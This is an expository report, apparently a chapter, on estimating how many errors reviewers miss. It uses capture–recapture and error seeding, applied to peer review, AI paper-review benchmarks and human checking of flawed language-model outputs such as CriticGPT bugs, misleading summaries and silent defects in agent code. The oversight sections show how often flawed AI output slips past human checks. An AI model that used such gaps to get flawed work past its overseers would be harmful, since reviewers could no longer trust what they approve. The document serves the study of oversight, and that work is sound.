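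More data will narrow a misleading confidence interval but won't correct it. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* compared a text search with a complete record of which results in a large computer-checked proof use results from other files. The sample contained 74,660 such uses, but the estimate's 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930. False matches in the text search inflated the estimate, and the interval doesn't account for them.

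In another 1998 paper, Wohlin and Runeson proposed a rival to capture–recapture, the detection profile method. It makes no explicit assumption about each reviewer's chance of catching each error. The steps are:

1. Count how many reviewers found each error.
2. Arrange the errors in order, from those found by the most reviewers to those found by the fewest, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. Plot the counts and fit a falling exponential curve, *m* = *A*e^(−*bx*), where *x* is an error's number and *m* is how many reviewers found it.
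4. Extend the curve to the right. The estimated total is the last whole number at which the curve is still at or above one half.

In the previous section's example, four reviewers found 18 errors: 2 were on all four lists, 3 on three, 5 on two and 8 on one. The fitted curve is about 4.15e^(−0.094*x*), which falls to one half at *x* = 22.5. This gives an estimate of 22 errors, so the reviewers missed an estimated 4. The jackknife estimate is 24 errors.

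The counts may not follow the exponential curve that the method fits to them. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give an example in which a team found 13 of 15 errors and at least two reviewers found each of the 13. The fitted curve falls so slowly that it gives an estimate of about 28 errors. They therefore used the curve only when at least as many errors were found by one reviewer as by two, at least as many by two as by three, and so on. Otherwise, they used a straight line.

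Even with this improvement, the method did no better overall than the best capture–recapture estimators. The researchers then combined the two, using the detection profile when the curve or line fitted closely and the jackknife otherwise. The combination was about as accurate on average and avoided extreme errors, whereas the jackknife alone had overestimated by as much as 87% for one team of five. Because the researchers chose and tested the rule on the same NASA documents, it still needs testing on others, as they acknowledge.

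Asking reviewers what share of the errors they think they found takes much less work than comparing their lists. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median relative error of zero. The median can be zero even when many guesses are far too high or too low, and a team can't easily defend a guess to someone who disagrees with it. Still, a team that compares lists could also collect guesses and see which estimates are more accurate.

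Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed these studies in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most of the work in software engineering consisted of evaluations, and that most of those recommended the jackknife estimator. The field lacked experience of using the estimates in practice.

### Where the known errors came from

Researchers need a document whose errors they already know to check an estimate's accuracy, and they usually get one by planting errors. Evaluations of capture–recapture therefore depend, as seeding does, on whether the known errors are like natural ones.

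The spelling mistakes Wohlin and colleagues used were the least realistic, since they were probably less varied than errors in a program's design. The NASA errors were more realistic. Some were mistakes people had made while writing the cash machine and parking garage documents, and others were mistakes in the satellite documents that had been found later in development. The organisers put them back for the experiments. But somebody had already found all of these errors once, so the hardest ones to find are probably missing.

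This can make the estimates look more accurate in two ways. First, the supposed true number may be too low. If a document has 15 known errors and 3 that nobody noticed, an estimate of 14 appears to be 7% too low but is really 22% too low. Second, the known errors may be more alike in difficulty than natural ones. That makes the test too easy, because overlap estimates are most accurate when all errors are about equally hard to find. Planted errors can have this problem even if their average difficulty is exactly right.

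False alarms can affect estimates in real inspections, but they did not in the NASA experiments because the organisers knew all the errors in advance. Two people also checked the lists so that different descriptions of one error counted as a match.

Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, studied natural errors in requirements documents that students had written for a project course and later used to build the software. They had each document inspected twice. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. The tendency to underestimate therefore also occurs with errors that weren't planted, though not in every case. Because there is no complete list of natural errors to check against, a study of this kind can't rule out errors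 that both inspections missed.

### Panels of AI reviewers

The minimum of four reviewers is based on people who worked independently. Four AI reviewers are easy to get, but several runs of one model don't meet the minimum, because they mostly find the same errors, as Claude's runs did in the tests described earlier.

Different models can also share blind spots, as the seven deletions in Litvak's psychology papers showed. A shared blind spot could be large. In the study of the computer-checked proof, the more careful text search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses. Some of the missed uses have no name in the text because the proof software adds them automatically, so comparing any number of text searches would never reveal them.

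Adding a different kind of reviewer can reveal errors that the others all miss. Suppose a document contains 100 errors, and four AI reviewers each have a 70% chance of catching each of 60 errors and no chance of catching the other 40. Together they find nearly all of the 60, and the jackknife estimate of the total is about 63. If a person with a 30% chance of catching each error then reviews the document, that person finds about 30, including about 12 of the 40 that the AI reviewers can't catch. The jackknife estimate from all five lists rises to about 84.

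Merging the four AI lists and comparing the result with the person's list would be better still. The merged list has about 59.5 errors, the person's has 30, and about 17.9 are on both, which gives an estimate of almost exactly 100 errors. This works because the person is equally likely to catch every error, so the AI reviewers' blind spot doesn't bias the estimate.

Real people won't catch the errors that AI reviewers can detect and the errors they can't at quite the same rate. If the person catches 40% of the detectable errors but only 15% of the others, the estimate falls to 75. If the person concentrates on what AI systems usually miss, the estimate will be too high. The person should therefore search the whole document.

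An organisation that wants to rely on a panel could first test it the way Briand and colleagues tested the NASA teams. It would give several AI systems documents with known errors, calculate the estimate for every possible team, and compare each estimate with the true number. Eleven systems would make 330 teams of four without any extra reviews. But these teams share members and documents, so they are far from 330 independent tests. Briand and colleagues therefore based their statistical tests on the eight documents instead of the hundreds of teams, and an organisation would likewise learn more from adding documents than from adding systems.

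## Errors planted in scientific papers: what human and AI reviewers missed

Medical journals were planting errors in papers to test their reviewers by the late 1990s. The method suits peer review because reviewers write down the problems they find, so an organiser can compare their reports with the list of planted errors. Most of these tests measure only the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. One study of published AI papers also counted confirmed natural errors, which allows a seeding estimate.

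### Expert reviewers at medical journals

Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of about two of them, so they missed about 75%.

The experiment was mainly about anonymity. Some reviewers got the paper without the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses they found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. One group received the paper in the usual way, unaware that it was part of a study. They didn't find a significantly different number of weaknesses either, so there is no sign that knowing about the test made people more careful, as it seems to have done in the forensic laboratories described earlier. But each group produced only about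 44 reports, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

The BMJ later ran a larger experiment to see whether training helps. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the errors that 607 BMJ reviewers found in three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed 71%, 70% and 67% of them.

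In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), by Schroter, Black and colleagues, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop after reviewing the first paper, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. In the second paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after that, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for earlier performance. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

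The untrained group's results also show how much a catch rate depends on the errors planted. All three groups found about the same number of errors in the first paper, but the untrained reviewers did worse on the second. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67), so the average should have risen if the papers were equally hard. The second paper's errors were probably harder to find. Without an untrained group, the researchers would have underestimated the immediate benefit of training.

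Hundreds of reviewers can't make up for a small number of planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, notes that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. That is enough to estimate reviewers' average performance on one paper very precisely, but the whole experiment contained only 27 major errors, all in reports of randomised trials.

Individual reviewers also varied a lot. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 28.7% chance of catching each of the nine errors, independently, it would have been only

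√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) ≈ 1.36

The variance was therefore about 1.96 times as large as this simple model predicts. Setting 1 + 8*ρ* equal to 1.96 gives a *ρ* of about 0.12, where *ρ* now measures how similar the results are within one reviewer's report. By this rough calculation, nine errors in one report provide about as much information as 4.6 independent ones. An editor will learn little about a reviewer from a single seeded paper.

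### Errors that reviewers don't report

A reviewer who doesn't mention an error may still have noticed it. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. One fatal flaw can be enough for an editor to reject it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who recommended rejection listed more errors than the others, when it would lead us to expect fewer. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that the way the trial assigned people to treatments could favour one treatment. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

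Reviewers were much less likely to miss that a paper should be rejected than to miss a given error. They reported less than a third of the major errors, but 70% of those who stayed in the study recommended rejecting the first paper, as did 58% of those who dropped out.

The number of errors each reviewer reports also varies surprisingly little between tests. Godlee's reviewers found about two of eight weaknesses, and Schroter's found about 2.6 of nine major errors. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial citing another study, in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. That works out at about two found per reader.

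These studies are too different to prove that reviewers have a fixed limit on how many problems they report. But if reviewers tend to report two or three however many a paper contains, the miss rate will depend heavily on the number of errors. A reviewer who never lists more than three will miss at least two thirds of the errors in a paper with nine, but could catch them all in a paper with three. The BMJ's miss rate of about 70% may therefore be too high for ordinary papers, which the researchers say are usually much better than the altered ones. The low-prevalence effect would instead raise the miss rate for ordinary papers.

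Reviewers can also bias a seeding estimate by leaving out errors they noticed. Suppose a reviewer notices every error but reports only the three worst. If the planted errors are all major and the natural ones all minor, the list will contain three planted errors and no natural ones, and the estimated number of natural errors will be zero. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for every error, however small, or by making separate estimates for major and minor errors.

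### AI reviewers on altered papers

AI systems can comment on every paragraph if asked, but some are designed to produce short lists. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* tested several systems on papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics, genomics and high-energy physics. The full set had 74 papers, but running the most expensive models on all of them would have cost too much, so the main results come from 24 papers, three from each area.

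The planted errors were of four kinds: small changes to a formula or number, such as a reversed sign; false claims; faulty reasoning, such as a circular argument; and mistakes in the design or analysis of an experiment. The table shows the share caught by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a single prompt, by the same model inside a program called OpenAIReview, and by a commercial service called Reviewer3.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | Reviewer3 |
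|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

OpenAIReview, which is from a laboratory in Chicago and is not an OpenAI product, checks a paper one passage at a time. It gives the model the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. This context helps the model find contradictions between distant parts of a paper, but gives it almost no help with errors visible within one equation. Nguyen and colleagues run the program's public website, so they have an interest in its success, although that alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between OpenAIReview and Reviewer3.

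Reviewer3 usually makes only 5 to 10 comments on a paper, but the model that wrote the errors had instructions to aim for 20 per paper. If a paper did contain 20 errors, a reviewer making ten comments could catch at most about half of them. Reviewer3's miss rate of 73.5% may therefore include errors it noticed but ranked too low to mention, as well as errors it didn't detect, much like the miss rates for human experts.

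Nguyen and colleagues used two steps to decide whether a reviewer's comment had caught a planted error. Each comment included a quotation from the paper, and a program first checked whether the quotation roughly contained the altered text. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the comment's explanation matched the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a catch. When an altered sentence contradicts another part of the paper, a reviewer who quotes only the other part gets no credit, even if the explanation is correct.

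Some apparent misses may also be due to flaws in the test. In the hand-checked sample, 5% of the planted errors were invalid and 12.5% were ambiguous. If the same shares held for the whole set and no system flagged any of the invalid or ambiguous ones, the best catch rate on genuine errors would be between about 75% and 87%, instead of 71.6%. These doubtful cases were mostly changes to numbers and false empirical claims, which may partly explain the low catch rate for small changes.

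The researchers also combined the errors caught by six models, all running inside OpenAIReview. Together, the models caught 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. Their separate miss rates ranged from 28.4% to 67.0%. If the models had missed errors independently, their combined miss rate would have been the product of the six rates, 0.7%. The actual rate was 16.7%, about 24 times as high.

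Those shared misses would make an overlap estimate far too low if they were genuine errors, but some may not be. The share that no model caught is close to the 17.5% of the hand-checked sample that was invalid or ambiguous. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether these were the same errors. The easiest way to find out would be to have experts check every planted error that all six models missed.

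As with Litvak's test, a seeding estimate isn't possible here, because nobody checked which of the systems' other comments were correct. The planted errors may also be unrepresentative. A language model wrote them, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that they may be easy for other language models to detect. In that case the detectability ratio would be below 1.

The FLAWS benchmark planted errors in papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT-5's 39.1% catch rate on FLAWS doesn't show that the model is much worse than GPT-5.5, because of the benchmark's filter for difficulty and its limit on excerpts. Another benchmark, SPECS, by Biswas and colleagues (2026), planted errors in papers from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. According to Nguyen and colleagues, SPECS varies which aspect of a paper a review should cover, whereas their own test varies the type of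 mistake.

### How much the instructions matter

In an August 2026 audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi found much higher miss rates after planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each error contradicted another part of the paper, which Alharbi left unchanged so that a reviewer could detect the conflict. For instance, the abstract might report a different speed-up from the results, or a sentence might describe a falling curve when the figure showed a rising one.

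Two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Mistral's Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. When asked simply for a review, they caught 12.1% of the errors. When also told to check numbers in the abstract against the results and compare claims about figures with the images, they caught 22.2%. The models and errors were the same in both conditions, so a miss rate needs to be reported with the instructions the reviewers received.

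The extra instructions described the kinds of contradiction that Alharbi had planted. They probably helped less with other kinds of natural error, such as an unsuitable experiment that the paper describes consistently. If so, the second catch rate, though higher, is less representative of natural errors than the first. An auditor who wants a seeding estimate should therefore not tailor the instructions to the planted errors.

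The catch rates also varied by type of error. With an ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant and then giving a *p*-value of 0.08. Neither model caught any of the sentences that reversed the direction of a trend. Showing the models the figures made them worse at finding errors and raised the scores they gave. When the models received no figures, about half of their reviews described figures anyway.

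A review was credited with catching an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong. Pixtral-Large judged whether each review had done so, although it had also proposed the errors and was one of the two reviewers. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92.1% of them, so biased judging is unlikely to explain such low catch rates. The models' age is a more serious limitation. Both date from around the beginning of 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the systems available by late 2026.

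### A seeding estimate for published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* provides both numbers needed for a seeding estimate. Its checker, built on GPT-5, looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and text that contradicts a table. It first lists possible mistakes, then removes those that seem to be false alarms. In 60 published papers, people confirmed 263 of the mistakes it flagged, about 4.4 per paper. In a separate test, it caught 60% of 90 planted errors.

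Dividing the confirmed mistakes by the catch rate gives

263 / 0.60 ≈ 438

The estimate is about 7.3 mistakes per paper, of which the checker missed about 2.9. The numerator is sound because it already excludes false alarms. Dividing it by the catch rate for planted mistakes is valid if the checker would catch natural mistakes in those 60 papers at the same rate, but it might not, for several reasons.

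The researchers planted the errors in five papers that members of their team had co-written. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six errors per copy, and ran the checker three times on every copy. Knowing the papers well should have helped them plant changes that were actual errors. They varied the difficulty, from simple miscalculations to errors that only a specialist would recognise. But they chose that range themselves, so it may not match the range in published papers.

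We can at least check whether the mix of error types affects the estimate. The checker caught 66.7% of planted errors in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references. Of the mistakes it flagged across all 2,500 papers, 54.0% were in mathematics, 9.3% in tables and figures, 31.4% in text and 5.3% in cross-references. If the 263 confirmed mistakes had the same mix, dividing the number of each type by its catch rate would give a total of about 426. This is close to the estimate of 438, so the mix of types is not a serious problem.

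Differences in difficulty within each type could matter much more. The natural mistakes had survived the authors' checks and peer review, which probably removed many of those that were easy to find, whereas the planted errors had not been through either. If the detectability ratio were 0.8, the checker's catch rate for natural mistakes would be 48%, and the 60 papers would contain about 548 mistakes, or 9.1 per paper.

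The choice of the 60 papers biases the estimate in the other direction, because the researchers drew them at random from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or mislead readers. Suppose every paper contained exactly one mistake and the checker caught 60% of them. If we kept only the papers with a catch, the checker would have found every mistake in that group, but dividing by 0.60 would still give 1.67 mistakes per paper instead of 1. Real papers contain several mistakes, so the bias is smaller than in this example.

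The full set of 2,500 papers avoids most of this problem because the researchers sampled them without regard to what the checker found. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of these were real, as in the 60 papers, it found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper, and dividing by 0.60 gives an estimated total of 6.5. This is a better estimate than 7.3 for published AI papers in general, although it assumes that false alarms were no more common in papers without a flagged substantive mistake.

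The small number of planted errors adds further uncertainty. If the results for all 90 were independent, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 50% to 70%, which would put the total for the 60 papers between about 378 and 530. But the errors came from only five papers, 18 in each. If *ρ* were 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the 90 errors would provide only as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the range for the total would widen to about 350 to 610.

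The study's severity labels are unsuitable for capture–recapture. The AI checker labelled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, people labelled 86, and both labelled 62. The checker had found all 263 mistakes, and the people classified them without searching the papers for others. The overlap of 62 therefore measures how far they agreed about severity, and it can't be used to estimate how many substantive mistakes the checker overlooked. Applying Pólya's formula would give 76 × 86/62, or about 105 substantive mistakes, and lead to the unsupported conclusion that both had missed only 5.

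### Experts and AI systems on the same papers

The roughly 30% of major errors that Schroter's reviewers caught can't be fairly compared with the 71.6% for OpenAIReview, because the two tests have very little in common. The experts looked for flaws in the methods of medical trials, in their own time and without pay, and many may have written only enough to justify a recommendation. The AI system had instructions to check every passage for a list of possible problems. The sources of the errors and the scoring rules also differed. A fair comparison would give both the same altered papers, ask both for a complete list of errors, and have someone score the lists without knowing who produced them.

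Nguyen and colleagues compared people and AI systems on the same papers, but these were unaltered submissions to the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. For 70 papers, they matched the official reviews with the combined comments of three AI systems. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both people and AI systems, and about 15 drew comments only from the AI systems. People also raised about 9 concerns per paper that no AI system raised, on matters such as scope, novelty and motivation.

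These averages can't be used to estimate overlap, because they count paragraphs and concerns, not confirmed errors. The difference in subject matter is more informative. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole. The AI systems wrote between 61% and 68% of the comments in the more technical categories, at or slightly above their 61% share overall. They were therefore ahead on technical points mainly because they wrote more comments, whereas people concentrated on broader questions. Many of those questions, such as whether an idea is new enough to publish, don't involve an error that someone could plant, so a test with planted errors gives people no credit for raising them.

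## Flaws inserted into language-model outputs: what people missed

Since 2022, researchers have used known flaws in summaries, code, scores and messages to patients to test how well people check language models' answers. In the four tests with figures below, reviewers working without extra AI help missed 56% to 73% of the flaws. In a fifth, experienced programmers caught far fewer bugs than AI systems did.

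### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries and tested whether it helped people find them. Contractors read a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and wrote two summaries of one aspect of it, one honest and one deliberately flawed. The flaw had to be severe but take readers a long time to notice. For example, the flawed summary might contradict something the passage only implied, or leave out an important detail. The contractors recorded the flaws they inserted, usually one per summary.

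Other contractors, who hadn't seen the passage before, then listed as many faults in the summary as they could. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, but to spend long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Working alone, they found the intended flaw 27% of the time. Reviewers who could also see up to eight criticisms written by the model found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the rate for people working alone was probably between 17% and 37%.

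The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged which criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of those from people working alone and 71% of those from people with AI help, so just over a quarter of each group's criticisms were false alarms. AI help raised the share of flaws people caught without making their criticisms much less reliable.

Reviewers also made valid criticisms that went beyond the intended flaw, on average 0.18 per summary without AI help and 0.24 with it. If we treat these as natural flaws, we can make two seeding estimates for the same kind of summary:

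0.18 / 0.27 ≈ 0.67 natural flaws per summary

0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53 natural flaws per summary

The standard errors are about 0.22 and 0.15, so the estimates are consistent with each other, but both could still be wrong. If both groups caught natural flaws at half the rate they caught planted ones, both estimates would be half the true number and would still agree.

People wrote these misleading summaries, but Saunders and colleagues also had contractors review model-written summaries with no planted flaws. Reviewers working alone criticised 54% of them, and reviewers with AI help criticised 78%. If every criticism was right, at least 78% of the summaries were flawed, and people working alone passed at least 31% of the flawed ones. Some criticisms were probably false alarms, so 31% is only a rough estimate.

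### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

OpenAI later ran a similar test with code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. To make test material, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.

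OpenAI gave the contractors an AI critic and told them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the AI critics to find. The researchers also trained other models to tell edited code from unedited code, to see whether the edits had left an obvious trace. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better.

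Other contractors then reviewed the code. They came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up in manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

Contractors compared the reviews four at a time without knowing who had written them. They read a description of the planted bug and rated how clearly each review had pointed it out, on a scale from 1 to 7. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did.

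McAleese and colleagues suggest three reasons, in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. They add that some programmers could surely beat the models, but that these reviewers were typical of the people OpenAI relied on.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the planted bug. In the study's training data, reviews by people averaged about 126 tokens and reviews by models about 310. People also raised far fewer false alarms and trivial objections than either model. The gap in catch rates therefore partly reflects how willing each reviewer was to report a doubtful problem, so it probably exaggerates the gap in their ability to recognise a bug.

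The choice of bugs could have affected the comparison in either direction. The test used bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which made it harder for AI systems, but CriticGPT had trained on bugs of the same kind. That training can't fully explain why CriticGPT beat the human reviewers, since ordinary ChatGPT, which didn't have it, also beat them.

Reviewers who started from a draft by CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. OpenAI later said that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can be instructed to report only the most serious and certain problems or as many as possible, so its catch rate depends on the instructions.

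### Two sets of bugs, neither of them representative

McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers. They chose answers to which an earlier contractor had given a low score and in which the contractor had pointed out a clear problem, so a person had already caught each of these bugs.

The inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than bugs that someone had already caught. Raters more often judged a human review complete when the code contained an already-caught bug. On those bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's in 63% of comparisons, whereas on inserted bugs they preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time.

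The natural bugs in this comparison leave out everything the first contractor overlooked, so the comparison doesn't establish that planted bugs are harder to find than natural ones, or that a seeding estimate would be too high. In the earlier example of a document with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, a reviewer caught 82% of the errors that someone else had already found, but only 50% of all errors. If the same reviewer caught 40% of a set of planted errors, using only the errors already found would give a detectability ratio of about 2, when the true ratio is 1.25.

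The researchers also studied natural bugs that didn't have to be found by a person first. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times and used tests to identify the working solutions. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and reviews by an early AI critic didn't significantly improve it.

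This is better evidence that some natural bugs are very hard for people to find, although these problems were also a selected sample. The researchers needed problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, and had to generate many solutions to get one that worked. The AI critic had only one attempt at each solution. The result therefore can't be used as a detectability ratio for ChatGPT's ordinary code.

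Training a model on inserted bugs can make its performance on them even less representative of its performance on other bugs. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from inserted bugs, and the version trained without an additional search step learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Its advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on bugs that people had already caught.

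Seeding could badly underestimate the number of missed errors if a reviewer catches the planted types of error more often than other types. Suppose a trained reviewer catches 90% of planted errors and 90% of natural errors of the same types, but only 30% of natural errors of other types. If 40 out of 100 natural errors are of other types, the reviewer will find 54 + 12 = 66 natural errors. Dividing 66 by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 73, which implies that the reviewer missed about 7 natural errors instead of the actual 34.

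### Problems in answers rated "flawless"

Reviewers of OpenAI's training data also missed flaws that nobody had planted. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", mostly for tasks that didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially.

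The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT criticised, not of all "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT had criticised a quarter of the whole set, 6% of the set would have had a confirmed serious problem.

In a separate comparison, a second contractor reviewed, without criticism from CriticGPT, answers that the first had rated "flawless", and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The difference between 24% with criticism and 6% without it suggests that the critic helped people find problems. The comparison doesn't show whether CriticGPT picked out answers that were more likely to be flawed, its criticism made the flaws easier to see, or both.

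The true share of "flawless" answers with serious flaws could also be higher than 6%, since the second contractor can miss things too. If second readers caught a third of these problems, the true share would be 18%. But some poor ratings may reflect a difference in taste. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug to look for. This is a practical advantage of planting bugs, even when they aren't representative.

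### Noticing a flaw and correcting it

In more recent tests, people had to act on the AI's output as they might at work. This makes the results more realistic, but a "miss" can then include flaws people noticed and didn't correct.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply to review and edit. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and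 only one doctor corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Counting edited drafts would therefore greatly overstate how many errors they caught. Of the doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

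Four errors are too few to represent the errors in real drafts. It is also unclear how the results apply to ordinary work. In the 2026 survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. If they caught a third of the errors in the part they checked and none in the rest, they would catch about 23% overall. The actual rate could be higher, because doctors in the simulation may already have skimmed some drafts, and those in the survey may have checked the riskiest passages.

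Review can also work much better. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed speech-recognition notes. If both figures count errors in the same way, review removed about 88% of them. A clinician who took part in the conversation probably knows better what the note should contain than a doctor reading a message from an unfamiliar patient. However, neither figure would include errors that everyone missed.

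*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured separately whether people noticed a flaw and whether they acted on it. The study used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to build an AI judge for teaching videos, and had 12 experts with teaching experience rate 12 videos. The experts first scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, rated how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

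The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had altered them. Of the 26 valid planted errors, 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the altered score 1 or 2 out of 5.

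By this rule, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores, meaning unaltered ones within a point of the reference score. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts also caught overly generous scores somewhat more often than overly harsh ones (51% compared with 40%), but these groups contain few errors.

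Experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's score. They revised 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. They had already scored the videos themselves, so an expert who disagreed with the AI often had nothing to correct. The low revision rate therefore does not measure how many errors would get through if experts had to approve or reject the AI's scores.

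*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) counted only correcting the flaw as a success. The researchers had 36 people use an AI coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the provided checks in another two. In the other two, it had a "silent" defect: the code passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

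The programmers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, so they weren't simply accepting the code unread. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In another four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

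Programmers' confidence was little help in telling whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left unresolved (79%). Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

The catch rate also depended on whether the programmers had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks, before seeing those results, and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they aimed them better and understood the results more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement. The earlier 28% rate is probably the better guide for people who never find out what they missed.

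There were only six different silent defects, and they varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people resolved the easiest, in which a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only 1 of 12 resolved the hardest, in which a scheduling program merged back-to-back classes because it used "<=" where it needed "<".

That one-symbol slip is the same kind of change as a standard mutant, and Mahmud's AI reviewers missed fewer than 2% of the mutants in chip designs. The code and tasks were different, but this suggests that AI reviewers can easily catch planted errors that people find hard to spot.

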